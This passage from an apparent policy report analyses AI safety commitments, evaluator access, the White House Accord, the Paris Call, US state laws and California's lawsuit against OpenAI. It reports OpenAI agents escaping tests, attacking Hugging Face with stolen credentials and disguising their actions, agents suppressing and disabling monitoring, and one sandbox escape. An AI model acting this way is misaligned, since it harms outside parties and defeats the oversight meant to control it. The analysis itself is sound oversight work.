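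Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition for METR. The letter allows exceptions only for other people's sensitive data, but Anthropic also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. Privileged material could include the company's internal analysis of an incident, if lawyers directed the investigation.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of evaluators, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Korbak went further after the announcement, writing that "employee-like access" had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He had a grievance against the company, but he also knew its work with outside investigators better than almost anyone.

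The published terms support Mowshowitz. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Most people would not call it an employee's access if someone could speak only to approved colleagues, and only about a few assigned subjects. Apollo's four months are also not "ongoing" unless something follows them.

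OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It says it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. There is some evidence that the relationships are deepening. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo will publish two reports and can discuss the redactions. The four new agreements also cover much more than the two visiting researchers did.

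The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic faced it too and still announced employee-like access for METR 33 days after the pledge. OpenAI took 65 days to announce something narrower. Its recent experience with the Hugging Face investigation should have made the task easier, but it also gave the company more reason to worry about what evaluators might publish.

OpenAI says in its announcement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz points out that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord asks only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, a standard Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets. If OpenAI comes to measure its obligations by the Accord instead of the pledge, the first phase could be enough to meet them.

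OpenAI had not kept the pledge by the end of November, but it had not clearly broken it either, because Altman set no deadline. A dated plan for the second phase would make the company's account more convincing, particularly if it let evaluators choose their own subjects and talk privately with any employee who approached them. Without such a plan, the "first phase" could last indefinitely without OpenAI admitting it had abandoned the pledge.

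### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The evaluators' letter cites posts supporting embedding from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but none from Meta. Musk's post read, in full, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that it backed Amodei's argument without outlining a specific policy. The post is therefore not a reasonable basis for holding xAI to a detailed promise.

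Press coverage in October and November described signed arrangements to embed outside evaluators only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four companies may be negotiating privately, as Anthropic was for weeks before its announcement. But a company that had already let evaluators in would have strong reason to publicize it while the industry was under so much criticism. Google, Meta and xAI have at least accepted the Accord's clause on outside evaluators, which Microsoft did not sign.

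Google and Meta had also given an outsider unusual access before any of these pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR found that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pilot shows that Google and Meta can accommodate outside evaluators when they want to, but it was a one-month study of one kind of risk rather than a standing arrangement.

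### The first published findings

No report under Anthropic's October terms or OpenAI's November agreements seems to have appeared by late November. The summary of the METR and Redwood pilot, published on 22 October, came from an embedded evaluation, but that evaluation began before the pledges and on much stricter terms.

METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November is closer to what the pledges describe. METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work started well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

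METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, which an evaluator with access only to public products could not have done.

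Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

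That is a strong argument for withholding the details, and Anthropic did allow the unflattering main conclusion to be published less than two months after its chief executive called for a slower pace. But Anthropic alone decided what to withhold. The predefined categories in METR's October terms should constrain such decisions more, although a broad reading of a category such as trade secrets could lead to much the same result.

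Outsiders could compare even the redacted report with Anthropic's commitments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

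METR has promised that its report under the new terms will describe the scope and limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The report would be due by mid-January 2027 on the quarterly schedule that GovAI recommends.

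## The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the US–China incident channel

OpenAI presents its evaluator contracts as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, so the extent of those commitments matters. The Accord is one of three agreements from the autumn of 2026 that cover overlapping subjects, though no company or government takes part in all three. In late September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Days later, six American companies signed the Accord, and on 9 November ten companies and six governments signed the Paris Call.

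### The Accord's four points

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord after a roundtable with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and calls it a four-point plan. He doesn't number the points, but his summary and Business Standard's together describe four arrangements:

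1. The company adopts internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment.
2. It gives its oversight staff enough authority to make sure models don't hack or enter systems they were never meant to enter.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company, assesses it.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews progress reports on the controls.

Everyone who receives information under this plan works for the company, sits on its board or was chosen by it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, make the same criticism in an essay in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. They point out that the Accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

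The Accord might still have helped at OpenAI in the summer, because a team with clear authority over the agents' message board might have stopped the hacking evaluations before the attack on Hugging Face. But nothing in the Accord would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or any official about the attack.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and defended self-policing by saying that models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Complexity is a reason to choose outsiders carefully, but it doesn't show that they can't do the work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a good deal about OpenAI's agents in six days.

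Duball notes that when asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can still act on broken promises, but a vague promise gives it little basis for doing so, and the Accord was quite vague in September.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress cannot agree on, so the Accord may have to last some time.

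### The dates set on 3 December

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and according to CNA the White House then announced dates. (Its list of those present has SpaceX where the Accord has xAI. Both are Elon Musk's companies.)

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
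| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

The Accord's weakest wording applies to the only check on whether a company has kept it. A company whose committee hasn't met by February can say that it aimed to meet. Even a committee that meets on time may have little to review, because the minimum standards are due the same day and the auditor may have started only a month earlier.

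The dates are still an improvement, even though they were set 65 days after the signing, because outsiders can now ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. The other milestones are harder to check, since a company can form a team by renaming an existing one, and "minimum" standards mean little until someone defines the minimum.

The auditor deadline will be most informative about Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators under contract when it was set and can probably meet it with little extra work. None of the dates applies to incident reports.

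Lee and Hedlin want federal rules that give auditors a clear mandate, a duty to report and real independence, with an industry association or a government agency choosing and paying them. An association would be the weaker option, because the companies under audit would presumably be its members. A government agency would need funding, and Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISSI, the renamed American testing centre, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, AISI. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. If CAISSI tested only the American models, its budget would come to about $250,000 for each.

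### What the Paris Call says about evaluation

The Paris Call is broader than the Accord and more loosely worded. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as building on earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process. The signatories' three main commitments are to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accept responsibility according to their role, and share information about incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives these commitments in full.

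Under the first, they agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A common format would let outsiders compare developers' results. Today one developer may report how often a model resisted an attack, while another reports only that its model "performed well". The text doesn't specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

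The clause on outside evaluators is much weaker. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase allows a company to keep this promise without changing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic already have fairly demanding arrangements, but a company that has never given outside evaluators access could continue to refuse it.

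The wording is firmer elsewhere. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, without the Seoul text's exception for commercial secrets. They also commit to having mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training or tests, so a commitment limited to released products would not have covered them.

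The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. The effect of this promise depends on the authority. France, Finland and the Netherlands already apply the EU's AI Act, so the clause adds little there. The US government, the authority closest to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign the Call and has mostly preferred voluntary standards.

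### What it says about incident alerts

The heading of the third commitment, on incidents, is stronger than the text below it. The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the details they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, described this as a commitment to strengthen early warning and notification, which is more than the signatories agreed to.

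The range of events is broad, including serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" (the term US agencies had used in guidance three weeks earlier) and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase seems to cover near-misses, which the EU's legal definition of a serious incident leaves out.

Suppose a monitor stops an agent just before the agent leaves its test environment. Neither the Accord nor the Paris Call requires the company to tell anyone outside. Under the Accord, the internal team might mention the incident in a progress report to the board committee. Under the Paris Call, the company would recognise the value of telling a government or a competitor in good time.

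| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears about an incident | Internal team, outside assessor, board committee | Governments and other companies, none of them named |
| Deadline for reporting | None | None; information should be "timely" |
| Near-misses | Not mentioned in published summaries | Apparently included, as "precursor signals" |
| Outside assessment | An auditor by 31 December 2026 | Where appropriate, consistent with existing arrangements |
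| Publication of results | Not mentioned in published summaries | Non-sensitive findings, in a shared repository |
| Penalty | None announced | None in the text |

The governments make the most definite promise about raising the alarm, which is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Many employees might welcome one after the dismissals at OpenAI. But most OpenAI and Anthropic staff work in the United States, and a channel run from Paris or Ottawa can keep an employee's name secret without being able to stop an American company from firing her if it learns that she made a report.

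Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk, meaning no capability or danger at which all the companies agreed to stop. The criticism fits the text, which has no timetable or penalty. The companies would probably not have accepted shared limits in a single afternoon's meeting, but they could have accepted a date for the first entry in the repository.

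### Who signed the Call

Official sources disagree about who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, shown in the next table, and four civil-society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the ratings group SaferAI. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

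The Canadian list is more likely to be right. Japan's government said publicly on 10 November that it had not joined. The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders attended the meeting, according to the French communiqué that ABC Color reported, so somebody probably copied the attendance list. Stanciuc, writing later on 10 November, still counted six countries and ten companies.

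Some early reports, such as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), counted seven companies, probably because of a similar mix-up. Executives of seven companies took part in the meeting, but ten companies signed.

The French and Dutch versions say the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. The omission makes little practical difference, because the sentence describes a consensus and not a commitment.

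The Call remains open to new endorsements, so these lists may grow.

### Companies that signed one text and not the other

| Company | Home country | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | No |
| Meta | United States | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes | No |
| xAI | United States | Yes | No |
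| Microsoft | United States | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face | United States | No | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | No | Yes |
| Domyn | Italy | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Yes |
| Sakana AI | Japan | No | Yes |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | No | Yes |

Some of the gaps probably mean nothing. The Accord came out of a White House meeting with American chief executives, so a French or Canadian company had no obvious occasion to sign it. Microsoft's absence is more surprising because it has a testing agreement with the US government, but it may not have been at the meeting.

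Google's and Meta's absence from the Call is more important, since both develop frontier models. BetaKit reported their absence but gave no reason for either company, though the pattern of signatures can make some explanations less likely.

Companies did not consistently follow their own governments in deciding whether to sign the Call. The US did not sign, but four of the eight American companies in the table did. Of all ten company signatories, only Cohere and Mistral come from countries whose governments signed. Washington's absence may have made some American companies reluctant to endorse a foreign text, but it did not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from signing.

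The Call's content could also have put some companies off. This explanation is weak for Google and xAI on incidents and evaluation, because both accepted the safety chapter of the EU code, which has reporting deadlines as short as two days. It is more plausible for Meta, which rejected the whole code and complained of legal uncertainty. Unlike the safety chapter, the Call also says that legal frameworks should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. That passage is addressed to governments, but a company's lawyers might not want to endorse it while courts are still working out who is liable when an AI agent causes harm.

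In another passage, developers are asked to acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards from models, which is easiest when anyone can download the weights. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed despite releasing models with downloadable weights, as did Hugging Face, whose business is hosting them.

The burden of compliance explains even less. OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting evaluators in, or were about to, so signing the Call added little to their work. But Microsoft also signed, though it had announced no embedded evaluators, and the clause about existing practices keeps the burden low for everyone.

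Short notice is another plausible explanation for the missing signatures. France told Japan about the meeting only late in the preceding week, according to the news agency Jiji Press. If companies got similar notice, some legal departments may not have finished reading the text. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Microsoft's legal department finished in time despite the company's size. The Call is still open, so companies that were merely late should sign within weeks. If a company still hasn't signed by spring, its absence would need a different explanation.

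With eight American companies, almost any theory will fit several of them. None of these fits all eight.

### Governments that took part without signing

Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, explained that the government was still considering its response in light of international discussions and should not prejudge a specific approach at this stage, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the meeting that she shared the aim of making frontier AI safe, but that there could be various approaches, including to oversight, and that she wanted more international discussion. She also promoted the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023, and said that Japan would host an AI summit soon.

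She seems to object to endorsing one model of supervision, not to sharing information, since she offered closer cooperation on sharing. The short notice may have mattered too, although Kihara mentioned it only when explaining why Takaichi attended.

Britain's position is less clear. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, but not whether Britain signed. Britain probably did not object to the text, because Burnham asked for something similar three weeks later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four guardrails, including that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts can check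 how developers manage risk.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting for the United States, but neither the United States nor China signed the Call. BetaKit gives no reason for either government's decision. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, had described Trump in September as rejecting the global AI rules that Britain wanted. The US decision is consistent with that view, but the view doesn't fully explain it because the Call is not a set of rules. Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone, which was an overstatement, since neither the United States nor China had signed.

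France has also been selective. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, the Paris Call praised a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" for helping to lay the groundwork. This seems likely to be the September text, which would mean France praised a document it had not signed.

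| Government | Text or forum it leads | Text it did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House Accord | Paris Call |
| France | Paris Call | September call for human oversight |
| Japan | Hiroshima process; a planned AI summit | Paris Call |
| United Kingdom | Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Paris Call, going by Canada's list |

Each of these governments has its own forum and stayed out of another country's. They may prefer documents they wrote, or each may have a separate objection. Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a text from a forum that another country convened, so leading a rival forum may partly explain why the others stayed out.

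Whatever the reasons for the absences, the Call's common framework for evaluation begins without the American and British governments, which run the two best-known testing institutes. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so Britain's absence may be easy to remedy.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call, but by then they had their own arrangement. Lee and Hedlin call the incident channel the most concrete result of Trump's September meeting with Xi. In the American account, reported in Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" as well as the channel. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The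 difference in name is harmless, but the two governments will also have to agree on what counts as an incident. They planned the next exchange for November.

Lee and Hedlin's main objection is that neither government reliably receives the information it would send. Reporting to the US government is still voluntary, bills that would require it have stalled in Congress, and the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator.

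China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad power over technology companies, but several bodies share the supervision of AI, including the cyberspace regulator and the ministries for industry and for science. Some of these bodies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand a company's newest models or inspect its internal logs. The government has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, so it has some knowledge of their work. Lee and Hedlin want it to set up its own testing teams with enough computing power.

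The objection is easy to put into numbers. The share of one country's incidents that the other government hears about is

d × r × f

where d is the share that developers detect, r is the share of those that they report to their own government, and f is the share of those reports that the government passes on. The figures below are invented.

| | d | r | f | Share that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
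| Starting point | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Governments pass on everything | 80% | 25% | 100% | 20% |
| Developers report everything | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

In this example, complete reporting at home adds 30 percentage points, while a perfect channel adds 10. But the result depends on the starting values. If governments passed on only 5% of what they knew, 1% of incidents would arrive at first, and complete reporting by developers would raise that only to 4%. A low f is plausible because a rival could learn from a candid report what a country's models can do and where their controls fail. Lee and Hedlin ask whether either government will use the channel, but they treat the flow of information from companies as more urgent.

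Chinese developers may find it especially hard to detect incidents. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, and Lee and Hedlin note that developers know much less about how people use, modify and misuse a model once they have published it. A Chinese developer might never learn that somebody else's copy of its model had hacked a hospital. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are working on a scheme that would partly remedy this by sorting models before release. Green models are safe to publish in full. Developers would release yellow ones in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back red ones until a review is complete.

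Either government could raise r without the other's agreement by requiring its own developers to report. The US Congress has not done so, but some American states have.

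## American state laws and California's suit against OpenAI

California, New York and Illinois have each turned some of the voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report certain incidents to the state and, in Illinois, hire an independent auditor. Only California's law was in force in the summer of 2026, and state officials concluded that it did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. California's November suit against OpenAI relied on older, more general laws.

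### What the three statutes require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin (2025) called it the country's first law on frontier AI safety. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 largely share its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
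|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
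| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Start of audit duty | – | – | 1 January 2028 |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In all three states, the strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers' models might also become dangerous one day and require another law.

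Latham & Watkins point out that the other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's audit. The audit requirement is close to what the White House Accord asks for, but it is mandatory and takes effect a year after the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. The audit checks whether a company complies with its safety framework, so a company whose framework promises very little might pass easily. The developer also hires the auditor, as it does under the Accord.

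### Which incidents count

All three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.
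3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena worked through its conditions in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents tried to pass a test with stolen information, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had hidden their actions. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage, far short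 of mass casualties.

The case for deception became stronger on 26 August, when the investigators from METR and Redwood reported that some agents had disguised their actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services had told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Snow may have relied on the catastrophic-risk condition, in which case the investigators' findings would not have changed his answer.

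Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what it implies about catastrophic risk, without an investigation. The law therefore doesn't require a report until these questions are answered, even though the report would help answer them. They would base reporting on how much officials could learn from an event, and would include unexpected behaviour and security failures that harmed nobody.

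Most of the other incidents do not meet the definition. The assessments in this table are tentative, except those made by state officials.

| Incident | Death, injury or catastrophe | Deception of the developer | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | None reported | Some agents disguised actions | No, according to the state |
| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | None reported | None reported | Probably not |
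| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | None | The tip was false, but aimed at the police | No |
| Anthropic: US visa applications | None | None reported | No |
| OpenAI: agent reaches an outside chatbot on 20 September | None | Possible, since it got past the sandbox | Unclear |

A stronger candidate may be a weakness OpenAI disclosed in early October. The company had discovered that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The weakness wouldn't qualify if no agent had exploited it. If agents did so deceptively during ordinary work, only the condition about catastrophic risk would remain in doubt.

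### How the definition became so narrow

California's legislators narrowed the definition of an incident while SB 53 was still a bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. If the earlier text covered any loss of control, even one that injured no one, it would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident.

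SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further by requiring annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. As its author, he knows the bill well, but he was also running for Congress and had an interest in making that claim.

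The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower law, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable for routine break-ins, because a state office flooded with reports of them would learn little, but an attack by about 700 agents on another company was not routine.

### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

The state laws cover far fewer events than the voluntary texts. The federal practices of October 2026 call for developers to report near-misses, while state law counts a near-miss only if it involves a particular kind of deception. Reports required by state law can also be shorter than voluntary ones. OpenAI's voluntary report on Hugging Face was 37 pages long, but Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

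The laws add a named recipient, a deadline and a penalty. California also offers some confidentiality. Its statute exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on to the legislature, the federal government or another agency. This keeps reports from competitors and journalists, but it is less reassuring to companies worried about the state itself, because the Attorney General, who enforces the law, is among the officials who can pass reports on.

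To cover models that the public never sees, California also requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The statute also allows "another reasonable schedule" chosen by the developer, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials could learn more from these summaries than from incident reports, but only if companies carry out substantial assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying disclosure to risk assessments rewards companies for making fewer or weaker ones if there are no minimum standards for the assessments.

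SB 53 also makes developers' own safety frameworks enforceable. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Such a complaint could only have embarrassed OpenAI before 2026, but under SB 53 it was an accusation of breaking the law. The accusation alone doesn't establish that OpenAI did so.

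It is hard to tell whether companies comply with the reporting rules. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. No count of the reports California has received appears to be public. The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027, and a similar report in Illinois is due to start on 1 January 2028, according to Hoodline (2026). A low number in the first Californian summary could mean that companies had few serious incidents, that they failed to report some, or that the definition excluded nearly everything.

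### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He makes two claims, neither under SB 53, and no court has ruled on either.

The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will handle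 dangerous capabilities.

This claim uses voluntary promises as evidence. In 2023, lawyers warned that the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken AI safety promise as deception, and California is now making a similar argument under its own law. If California wins, companies will have more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to word new ones vaguely.

The second claim, public nuisance, would apply equally to a company that had promised nothing, so a company can't avoid it by keeping its commitments vague. A public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe tests could hurt so many companies, public bodies and people online that the tests' benefit to society doesn't justify them. The attacks known so far did limited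 damage, so the court will have to decide how much weight to give potential harm.

OpenAI had already found suspicious login credentials among its agents' files when it and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July. The complaint is less favourable to OpenAI on this point than the public record, saying that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face informed it. The state's broader criticism is better supported, because OpenAI's report lists warning signs from late May onwards.

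The state also describes a failure that occurred after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The detection was far faster than in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took a week to connect to its agents, but the incident also shows that detecting an escape doesn't stop the agent unless the alarm is set up to halt the run.

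### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state has not alleged that the other incidents were attacks of similar seriousness. The number comes from OpenAI, and the published accounts don't explain what counts as losing control. Some incidents may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it was not supposed to reach.

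The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most

27/80 ≈ 34%

of the incidents it knew about. In the earlier formula for known incidents, this is an estimate of s, the share of detected incidents that became public, and it may be the first for a real developer. It is probably slightly too low, because outsiders sometimes published incidents that OpenAI had not. It also says nothing about d, the share of all incidents that OpenAI detected. Without similar figures for Anthropic, Google or Meta, nobody can tell whether a third is unusually low.

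Many of the undisclosed incidents may not have deserved a public announcement. But sending an official a confidential list, with one line for each incident, would have been little burden for OpenAI, and the official could have seen whether the company was leaving out trivial events or serious ones.

### The dispute over information

Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, alleging that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply". His office wanted details of every incident OpenAI knew of. It says it received some public information, blog posts that it calls self-serving, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

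OpenAI has not published its replies to the subpoena, so outsiders have only the state's description of them. A company facing a likely lawsuit would normally hand over documents slowly, on its lawyers' advice, and this may have looked like stonewalling to the state. The state did obtain the total, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI provided it because of the subpoena or volunteered it. Casar asked Anthropic a similar question but had no power to compel an answer.

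### The remedy and OpenAI's response

California wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of any profits from the misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. But an injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI, because a judge could enforce changes to its testing, which no voluntary agreement can do.

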